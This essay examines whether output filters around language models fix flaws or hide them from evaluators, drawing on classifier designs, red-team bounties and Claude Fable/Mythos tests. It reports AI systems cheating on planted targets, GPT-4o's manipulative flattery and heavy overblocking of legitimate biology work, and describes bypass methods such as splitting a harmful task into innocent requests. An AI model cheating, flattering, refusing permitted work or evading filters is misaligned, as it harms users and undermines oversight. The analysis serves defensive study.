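# Whether output filters fix AI model flaws or hide them from evaluators

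## Output filters, safety training and what counts as a fix

An output filter is a separate program that reads what an AI model has written and blocks, replaces or reroutes it before it reaches the user. AI companies use filters because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce dangerous text, such as working attack code or help with a biological weapon. The other common remedy is to train the model further so that it declines to write it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, do both.

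Retraining changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, while an output filter leaves the weights unchanged and screens what the model produces. The two can look identical to someone using a chat window. People disagree about whether a filter fixes anything, partly because they use the word "safe" to mean several different things.

### The parts of a wrapped system

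Commercial chatbots usually run a request through an input filter first. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and it can stop the request before the model answers. It may check far more than the user's latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the check for Fable 5 and 5.1, two of the company's most capable public models, also covers memory, search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

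The operator also places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation. The underlying model, meaning the trained network on its own, then reads everything and writes an answer. Safety training takes effect at this point. The developer has already adjusted the weights so that the model tends to decline harmful requests, and the model writes any refusal at this stage itself, with no other program involved.

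An activation probe is a small classifier that can run alongside a model, reading its internal signals instead of its text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) contrasts it with an external guard, which has access only to the input and output text. External checks run in sequence with the model, so each one adds delay. Because a probe runs at the same time as the model, it can stop an answer partway through.

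The output filter checks the answer itself. If the filter flags the answer, the system either refuses or falls back, meaning it hands the request to another, usually weaker, model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a fallback to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. The user gets a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Programmers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get no automatic fallback unless they set one up.

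Real systems don't follow this order neatly. For cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic and sends anything cyber-related to a separate language-model classifier. The two results together determine whether the traffic is blocked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists similar layers around Astra, a model with advanced hacking skills. It also lists offline detection, which looks for abuse after the fact and so cannot stop the abusive output it detects. Users interact with the wrapped system, which is the network together with its filters, system prompt and routing.

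### Capability, propensity and delivered harm

Capability is what a model can do at its best. Propensity is how often it behaves a certain way under given conditions. Delivered harm is the harm that reaches people.

One of OpenAI's tests shows that a more capable model can have a lower propensity to cheat. The company gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and planted forbidden targets that offered a way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for those targets in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off. Astra, which OpenAI rates as considerably more capable at hacking, never did. Delivered harm was nil in both cases because the targets were decoys.

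Refusals interfere with measuring a model's capabilities, so developers also keep a helpful-only version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Propensity is harder to measure, because it changes with the conditions even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, with the production filters off. The same model gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53% of the time on the company's consumer site with a system prompt. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic deliberately selected harmful prompts for the main test and graded the responses strictly, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary user gets a harmful answer.

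### Delivered harm as a product of two rates

Let *p* be the rate at which the underlying model produces a harmful output under the conditions in question. Let *m* be the filter's miss rate, the share of those outputs that it lets through. Then:

rate of delivered harm = *p* × *m*

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model produces it and the filter then misses it. The delivered rate is therefore *p*, the share of requests the model answers harmfully, multiplied by *m*, the share of those answers the filter misses. If *p* is 5% and *m* is 4%, the model answers 5,000 of 100,000 requests harmfully. The filter stops 4,800 of those answers and misses 200, so the delivered rate is 0.2%.

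A filter changes *m* and leaves *p* alone. Retraining changes *p*, and so does a system prompt. Having no filter is the same as having an *m* of 100%, which gives a simple way to compare the remedies:

| | *p* | *m* | Delivered harm | Delivered harm if the filter fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Filter only | 5% | 4% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Retraining only | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
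| Both | 0.2% | 4% | 0.008% | 0.2% |

A filter alone and retraining alone both give users 0.2% here. They differ in the last column because a filter protects users only while it works.

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, reports that one set of Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to under 5%. If 86% is *p*, the classifiers missed fewer than about 6% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber attack tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. That suggests a large fall in *p*, but these are two different models, and responses that are not refusals are not always harmful.

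The formula simplifies real systems. The miss rate *m* is an average over the harmful outputs the model produces. Retraining that removes the crude ones may leave subtle ones that the filter catches less often, so *m* rises as *p* falls. Attackers look for requests where both numbers are high, so averages over ordinary traffic can badly understate the risk they pose. Falling back to a weaker model adds another term, because that model has its own *p*.

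The formula omits false positives, but it should include them, because a filter that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a detector in which Claude assesses each conversation just after responding. With false positives held to 1%, the detector flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its miss rate is therefore 22% for all potentially harmful conversations and 6% for high-priority ones, both measured against another classifier's labels.

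### Fixed, contained and hidden

A flaw is *fixed* if the underlying model no longer does the harmful thing. In the formula, this means *p* is close to zero for the bare network and stays there when conditions change. Fable 5.1's lower rate with a system prompt is not a fix, because the old rate returns when anyone uses the model without that prompt. A good score after retraining does not prove a fix either, since training can suppress a behaviour without removing it.

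A flaw is *contained* if the model would still produce the flawed output but something around it reliably stops that output, even when people are trying to get past the filter. An *m* of 4% on everyday traffic may be adequate for rude language but hopeless for weapons instructions, where getting past the filter once could be enough to cause serious harm.

A flaw is *hidden* if the model would still produce the flawed behavior but evaluators cannot tell. A hidden flaw may or may not be contained. The worst case is a flaw that is both hidden and uncontained, as when a filter blocks the outputs evaluators usually test for but misses the ones attackers look for.

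### Two views of what a filter does

On one view, only the behaviour of the whole system matters. An industrial press can crush a hand, but nobody calls it defective for that. The factory fits a guard, and an inspector judges the press with the guard on. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes this as the usual practice in traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use. Frontier AI researchers, however, typically study what a model might do apart from any particular application.

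Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, is the best-known statement of this view for language models. Their main example is the phishing email. The email itself is an ordinary message with a link, and the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model doesn't have access to. A model would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all in order to refuse to write phishing emails. They conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model, but they allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

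The essay supports output filters less than it may seem to. The outside defences it refers to are things like email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work close to where the harm happens. An output filter that reads only the email lacks the same information that the model lacked when writing it. Filters that can draw on an account's whole history have less of this problem, and the essay describes that kind of retrospective detection as much easier than building safety into the model.

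Filters also have practical advantages. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a defence in the weights cannot change without retraining and does not carry over to the next model. A filter also lets a developer apply different rules to different users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model, but approved organisations can use Mythos for biomedical or cybersecurity work that Fable's safeguards restrict. In such cases the developer does not want a fix in the sense defined above, because training the knowledge out of the weights would take it away from the approved researchers too.

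The opposing view is that a fix must address the cause of the flaw. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight around it. A filter improves the oversight but leaves the model's own pattern in place, so the pattern can reappear wherever the filter is absent. OpenAI similarly says that the monitors watching Astra for unauthorised actions "cannot replace good alignment", and that it wants future models never to trigger them. However, OpenAI is referring to a model acting on its own, not to filters against misuse by customers.

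This view also holds that developers tend to repair the flaws they hear about, and that a filter means they hear about fewer. In the worked example, the filter cuts the harmful answers that users could complain about from 5,000 to 200. Complaints then become about 25 times rarer although the model is no better, and there is less pressure to retrain it.

Both views have weaknesses. Comparing an output filter to a machine guard assumes that the filter will hold whatever the model does. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) call for a barrier that nothing can bypass at the moment a robot acts. Control software that keeps a robot arm from hitting things comes reasonably close. Language models that judge a robot's plans do not, because clever inputs can manipulate them, and an output filter for text is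 much more like those models than like a physical guard. But Kim, Chen and colleagues are equally doubtful about relying on the model alone, since even a well-trained model will sometimes fail in a new situation, with no other safeguard to stop the failure from taking effect.

The argument about lost information overlooks logging. A filter that blocks 4,800 outputs can also log them, which gives a better record of the model's faults than complaints would have. Zhang and colleagues say that their detector has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods did not identify. Logging can therefore move the information from the public to the operator, and whether a repair follows depends on what the operator does with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it,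 and that blanket rules excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right, though it leaves open which flaws should be handled in the model and which around it.

### Why one filter can both contain and hide

An output filter contains a flaw to the same degree no matter who examines the system, but whether it hides the flaw depends on what that person can see. In the worked example, the operator who reads the logs knows that the model produced 5,000 harmful answers, and an outside tester with access to the bare model can measure the 5% rate directly. The flaw is hidden only from a tester limited to the public product, who finds a rate of 0.2% and would find the same rate if the developer had retrained the model and used no filter.

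Notices to users help only partly. A user who sees a label showing that a weaker model took over knows that a filter fired, but cannot tell whether the stronger model would have given a harmful answer, because filters also fire on harmless requests.

An episode from June 2026 shows that whether a safeguard is hidden depends on the observer, although it involved a restriction on a useful skill and not a flaw. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to limit the model's help with building rival frontier models without users noticing. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the plan, which said that there would be no fallback and that the safeguards would work through methods such as altering the prompt. Page 13 of the system card, the long technical document released with the model, disclosed the restriction, but a user would have seen no sign of it during a conversation. Understanding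 AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the immediate outcry among AI researchers and policy writers. Within 48 hours Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

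## How deployed filters work and which flaws they catch

An output filter's miss rate depends on how the developer builds it and on the kind of flaw. Anthropic's filters are the most useful example because the company has described in some detail how it builds them. Most of the evidence on how well they work also comes from Anthropic or from testers it hired under contract.

### From a written list to a score for every token

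*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method for building a filter. It starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block and what it should allow. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the blocked topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed topics include high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. Listing allowed topics helps limit false positives, since much harmless chemistry superficially resembles the forbidden kind.

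The researchers then turn the list into training examples. A helpful-only model writes requests that cover the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model discards any refusals. The researchers make more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by rewriting them with known bypass techniques. They also have a model generate new attacks. To keep the filter from flagging too much, they add a large pool of harmless text collected from contractors.

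They then fine-tune two language models on this material, one to judge requests and one to judge answers. After every token (a word or part of one), the output classifier gives a new score, which estimates the probability that the *complete* answer will be harmful, given only what the chatbot has written so far. It scores unfinished answers because chatbots display their answers as they write them. A finished answer would be easier to judge, but the user would already have read it.

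In simplified notation, training minimises

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(*y*, *s*ₜ)

where *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *s*ₜ is the score after *t* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from *y*. The sum runs over every position in the answer. The next-token term keeps the classifier in practice at ordinary language prediction, and λ sets how much that counts.

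A filter can't undo its decision to stop an answer, so a single false alarm ends a harmless answer. Training therefore moves gradually from using the score at each token to using the highest score so far. Suppose the scores run 0.02, 0.10, 0.65, 0.30 and the system stops an answer when a score exceeds 0.5. The answer stops at the third token, and the later drop to 0.30 makes no difference. Training on the highest score so far penalizes the classifier for that one spike if the answer was harmless.

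A classifier's threshold is the score at which it blocks text. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most bypass attempts within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the filters to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Lowering a threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones, and it doesn't make the classifier better at telling them apart.

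### What the 2025 tests measured

The paper's best-known results come from two different systems, which are easy to run together.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws, and estimates that 183 were active. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal bypass. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail a helpful-only model gives. Nine reports got past six questions at that standard.

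One reported bypass, which at first looked universal, came from a fault in the software around the classifier. The fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's consumer site, which made it far too restrictive to use as a product. The thousands of hours of testing show that a filter is hard to beat when it can block that much, but they are much weaker evidence about a filter that customers would tolerate.

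The usable version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test of it on bypass attempts that used techniques absent from its training data. BlueDot Impact's report that the success rate fell from 86% to under 5% comes from this test. The test set contained only attempts that had worked on a helpful-only model, so 86% is not the success rate of a typical attempt. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. False positives rose more on chemistry questions.

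A smaller comparison in the same paper separates the effect of the filters from that of safety training. On a sample of prompts from the bounty, the helpful-only model gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer about 16% of the time, and the safety-trained model about 14%. Adding an input classifier to the safety-trained model cut its rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. In the terms used earlier, *p* was 14% and the two filters together had an *m* of about 3.6%. Safety training had barely lowered *p* on these prompts, which people had written to get past safeguards.

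### Judging the request and the answer together

The output classifier in the 2025 design read only the answer, and testers later found ways to obtain answers that looked innocent alone and were harmful only when read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and then repeatedly rescores the answer in light of it as the answer is generated.

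This worked better but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce that, the researchers added a first check that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the original one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the first check cannot refuse anything.

In the final system, the low-compute check is an activation probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it reuses signals that the guarded model has already computed. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

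Training such a probe is awkward because a dangerous answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues weight the penalty towards the stretches where the probe's danger scores are highest, which lets it score the opening as harmless and still flag what follows. They also average its score over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token doesn't trigger it.

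The probe passed about 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage, which adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. The combined score performed better than either score alone on recorded bypass attempts. A probe and a text classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two text classifiers do.

Paid testers attacked each design in turn. In the table, a "high-risk" bypass is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

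| Design | Running cost, 2025 design = 100 | High-risk bypasses found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

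The cost saving is large and clear. The robustness ranking is less certain, because the three newer designs had only one, two and five high-risk bypasses, too few to rank them against each other. Together they had 8 in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old design's rate. However, the designs guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the earlier paper. But their rebuild of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture probably explains little of that drop.

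Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal bypass. The bounty had found none against the previous design either, but expert testers outside the bounty found some with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. A bounty that finds no universal bypass is therefore evidence about how much effort one takes, but only weak evidence that none exists.

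### The filters on Claude Fable

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with this general design. SC Media, a security trade publication, reported that the model's cybersecurity safeguard already had the probe and classifier described earlier for Fable 5.1. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges about hacking and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. It weighted the data towards long tasks in which the model works independently, because those tasks make widespread abuse possible.

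Anthropic has published the categories behind this classifier, which sort cybersecurity work into four tiers:

- Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifier aims to block all of these.
- High-risk dual use covers things professionals do under contract and criminals do without one, such as breaking into systems or writing exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw. The classifier aims to block these too, because it cannot check who is asking.
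- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems. The classifier allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws. Any blocks here are likely to be mistakes.

This classifier does not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers cover some of the topics it excludes.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these requests as a "safety margin". A bypass that gets only slightly past the filter reaches material in this margin instead of the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

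Users noticed Fable's new classifiers. Anthropic (2026) lists four subjects that trigger them: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier AI models, and distillation (copying a model's abilities into a rival). Anthropic reports that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That may still be far more often than the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, although the figures are hard to compare because a session can contain many requests and Fable's filters cover whole subjects. Mowshowitz defends the trade, arguing that falling back to the weaker Opus model for 5% of queries is better than the realistic alternative, which was using Opus all the time. This holds for most users, but a biologist whose work falls almost entirely within that 5% gains little.

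Early attacks on Fable 5 had much the same results as those on its predecessors. A bug bounty of over 1,000 hours produced no universal bypass, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Later in June, Amazon researchers reported a narrower bypass. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

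#### Cutting the false positives

Anthropic then spent the summer reducing false positives. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe in detail which harmless uses to allow, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company says it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure for what the classifier now misses.

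For cybersecurity, the improvement came partly from changing the rules. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, is allowed to look for security flaws in human-readable source code but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does.

Robustness does not seem to have declined. In one internal test, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the protected model and can back up and retry whenever the filter blocks it. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. The outside firm 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, another testing firm, got useful information for 2 of 200 chat queries, both dual-use.

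Anthropic's own coverage test is less informative because the classifiers scored the maximum on it, so it can no longer distinguish a good filter from a better one. The external tests were also fairly short, and the contractors knew they were testing a safeguard for the company that had built it.

### Outside tests of the whole pipeline

Academic studies of bypasses have mostly attacked models without filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models with filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They paired each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, ran ten published attacks against seven models, and checked the requests and answers with six filters. All the filters could examine both except GradSafe, which reads only requests.

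Results for the TAP attack on Mistral-7B, a small open model, show how much the filters differ. With no filter, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

| Filter | Harmless prompts blocked | Plain harmful prompts caught | TAP answers caught from the output | TAP attempts passing every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5% | 77% | 34% | 28% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 96% | 69% | 8% |
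| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 33% | 55% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | does not apply | 11% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a filter | 14% | 99% | 95% | 1% |

Nearly all of the TAP answers were harmful, so the output column gives a rough miss rate for an output filter working alone: about 5% for o3, 31% for LlamaGuard and 66% for OpenAI's moderation service. When LlamaGuard checked the request as well as the answer, it let through only 8% of attempts. Its performance also varied by attack, and on the same model it let through 26% of attempts that used a technique called DrAttack.

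Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested, and that earlier studies may have overestimated the threat. The general point is sound, since an attack's success rate against a model without filters is a poor measure of the risk in a product that has them. But "at least one filter" is a low bar, because PromptGuard, one of the six filters, flags every prompt, including all the harmless ones. The case for filters rests mainly on the results for o3 and LlamaGuard.

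The harmless prompts were hard to classify. One, for example, asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved over recent decades. The false positive rates of 6% and 14% would be much lower on everyday traffic. Good filtering was also slow and expensive in this test. Using o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample, while LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds.

The larger limitation is that most of the attacks were designed to defeat a model's safety training rather than a filter. Participants in Anthropic's bounties knew a filter was there and changed tactics when it blocked them. Tests with fixed attacks therefore tend to overstate how well a filter works, and Xin and colleagues describe the contest between attackers and defenders as an arms race.

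### Flaws that a single exchange does not reveal

Filters are well suited to catching weapons instructions and attack code because the harm is in the text, and a person with the right expertise could label an example by reading it. The constitution is easy to rewrite for other dangers, and Sharma and colleagues suggest it could cover misbehaviour by the model itself. The filter could catch such misbehaviour only if it shows up in what the classifier reads.

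Bias often doesn't show in a single output. Suppose a model that screens job applications recommends 60% of the men and 50% of the equally qualified women. Each recommendation may be polite, well argued and defensible. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, it takes roughly 400 assessments from each group to distinguish a gap of that size reliably from chance. A filter of the kind described above checks one exchange at a time, so it could catch an openly sexist remark but not the gap. Even if someone else found the gap, the filter could not identify which recommendations to block.

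Omissions and confident errors are difficult for a different reason. A medical answer can leave out a dangerous drug interaction and still consist entirely of true sentences, so the filter would have to identify what was missing. To flag a confident error, it would have to produce the right answer, which the guarded model failed to do. Yet developers usually make the filter smaller and cheaper than the model it guards. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, built their final classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 to guard the larger Sonnet 4.5. A bigger filter with access to reference sources could check some facts, but checking an answer might then cost as much as generating it.

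#### Harm divided among innocent requests

An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that are each harmless. Trajectory Labs, another of Anthropic's contractors, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly known security flaws. It never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one was work its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational and left out the target and the overall aim. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim openly.

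Six of those ten sessions still produced no working exploit. The other four did, with a weaker model supplying the decisive steps. Anthropic argues that weaker models could probably have done something comparable on their own, in which case the breaks added little danger. The filter made no mistake on any individual request. An honest programmer might ask for the same explanations and small utilities, so blocking them would also block a good deal of ordinary work.

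Splitting a task is most effective at evading filters when the parts are in separate conversations. Xin and colleagues tested an attack called Crescendo, which works toward its goal gradually within one conversation, on two commercial models. LlamaGuard let through 4% of the attempts and o3 let through 1%, because the harmful direction was visible by the end. When the parts are spread across conversations or accounts, a system has to keep records and compare them to catch the attack. Anthropic now requires 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability, partly to find attacks that run across many requests. Like OpenAI's offline detection, this finds attacks only after they have happened.

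### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

The best-documented case of flattery suggests that it is no easier to filter than bias, even though a careful reader can often spot it in a single answer. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model praised users too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

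OpenAI traced the problem to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the model's flattery. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. Filters like Anthropic's have much the same focus, but the users in this case were not attacking anything.

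By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began withdrawing the update and restoring an earlier version of the model. Willison (2025) published the wording before and after that change to the prompt in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

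OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround, though an employee had initially described it as an antidote. In the terms used earlier, the new prompt lowered *p* for people using ChatGPT without changing the weights. The rollback took those weights out of service. Neither step retrained the faulty version, though OpenAI also announced changes to its training methods and later added flattery tests to its launch process.

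OpenAI's accounts do not mention an output filter among the remedies, and it is hard to see how one would have worked. Praise is flattery only if the user's essay or business plan didn't deserve it, so the filter would have had to judge the work as well as the reply. A filter trained on user ratings would also have learned to let flattery through, since those same ratings had probably helped cause it.

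Filtering would also be impractical for a flaw this common. Blocking weapons instructions affects few users because few ask for them. If 30% of everyday answers were flattering, a filter that missed 4% of them would still have to block or replace about 29% of everything the model wrote. Replacing the whole model was more practical, and OpenAI completed the rollback in about 24 hours.

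## One model with and without its filters: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's current products come much closer to isolating the effect of a filter than the GPT-4o flattery episode did, because OpenAI dealt with the flattery by replacing the whole model. Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered the same weights under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict filters for cybersecurity and biology. Approved organisations can use Mythos, which has some of those filters lifted.

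Anthropic has kept this arrangement through three releases: the 5 pair in June, the 5.1 pair in September and the 5.2 pair in November. The first pair was unavailable for a time in June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the pair came back with a new classifier. The most detailed measurements are of the 5.1 pair, and Anthropic made most of them.

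### What stays the same and what changes

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and so the same safety training. Mythos is therefore not a helpful-only model. With the production safeguards off, it still refused 90.3% of malicious requests in a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic had the helpful-only version run simulated social media campaigns, including one to discourage people from voting, on which it scored 29.5 out of 32. The ordinary version refused to take part. Since Fable and Mythos both have safety training, comparing them shows the effect of what surrounds the weights.

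Several things around the model differ between Fable and Mythos. Mythos has some filters, though fewer than Fable, and Anthropic relaxes them one subject at a time. In September, approved life sciences customers could get Mythos 5.1 with looser biology filters, and an equivalent scheme for cybersecurity was due to follow.

The two products also respond differently to a flag. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, requests flagged for cybersecurity went to Opus 4.8, and requests flagged for biology or AI research went to the newer Opus 5. A flag on Mythos could stop the answer but did not send the request to another model. Through the API, Fable blocks flagged requests by default instead of rerouting them, so the name Fable covers more than one setup of the model and its filters.

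The consumer site adds a system prompt to Fable conversations, and Anthropic does not generally offer Mythos there. In June, Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners that defend critical software. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations could apply through two expanded verification programmes, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity. Because different people use the two products for different work, comparing their complaints would reveal little about the filters, a problem that controlled tests avoid.

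### Hacking skill with the filters off

Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, developed a test of whether a model can turn a crash into an attack. The model gets 50 groups of crashes from Firefox 147. It must work out which ones are usable and build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another folder. Each model makes five attempts per group, or 250 in all.

With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working exploits, a success rate of 98%. Opus 4.8, which takes over from Fable on cybersecurity, produced 22 on the same test in June, a rate of 8.8%.

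| | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: attempts that gave a working exploit | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which the model reached the top score | 17 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| OSS-Fuzz: how often the model found at least a crash | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% | 61.5% |

In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, the model must find a flaw in open-source software without hints and then exploit it. A model earns the top score if it can redirect the program to run whatever an attacker chooses. The three newer models are about equally good at finding flaws but differ greatly in how well they exploit them. Filtering therefore matters most for exploitation, which is also where Fable 5.1's filters are strictest.

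The test behind the 98% figure left out Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and used flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model could break into real browsers, but it does show that the weights contain a skill that Opus 4.8 mostly lacks. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely completed the exploit.

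The evidence for Fable is less direct. Anthropic says the classifiers fired consistently across the hacking tests, making Fable 5.1's performance "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8's, so it did not report separate scores for Fable.

The June system card reports results from ExploitBench, a test that gives models up to 300 turns to attack known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5 collected an average of 10.75 out of 16 markers of progress, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8.

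So the stronger model typically worked for about 27 turns before being flagged. Where Fable falls back instead of blocking, the weaker model then continues the conversation with any progress already made, so Fable's true score could be somewhat higher than Opus 4.8's. It could also be lower, since Anthropic's Opus models have their own cybersecurity filters. Neither effect seems likely to close the gap between 98% and 9%, but a measured score for Fable would be better evidence than an inference from how often the classifiers fired.

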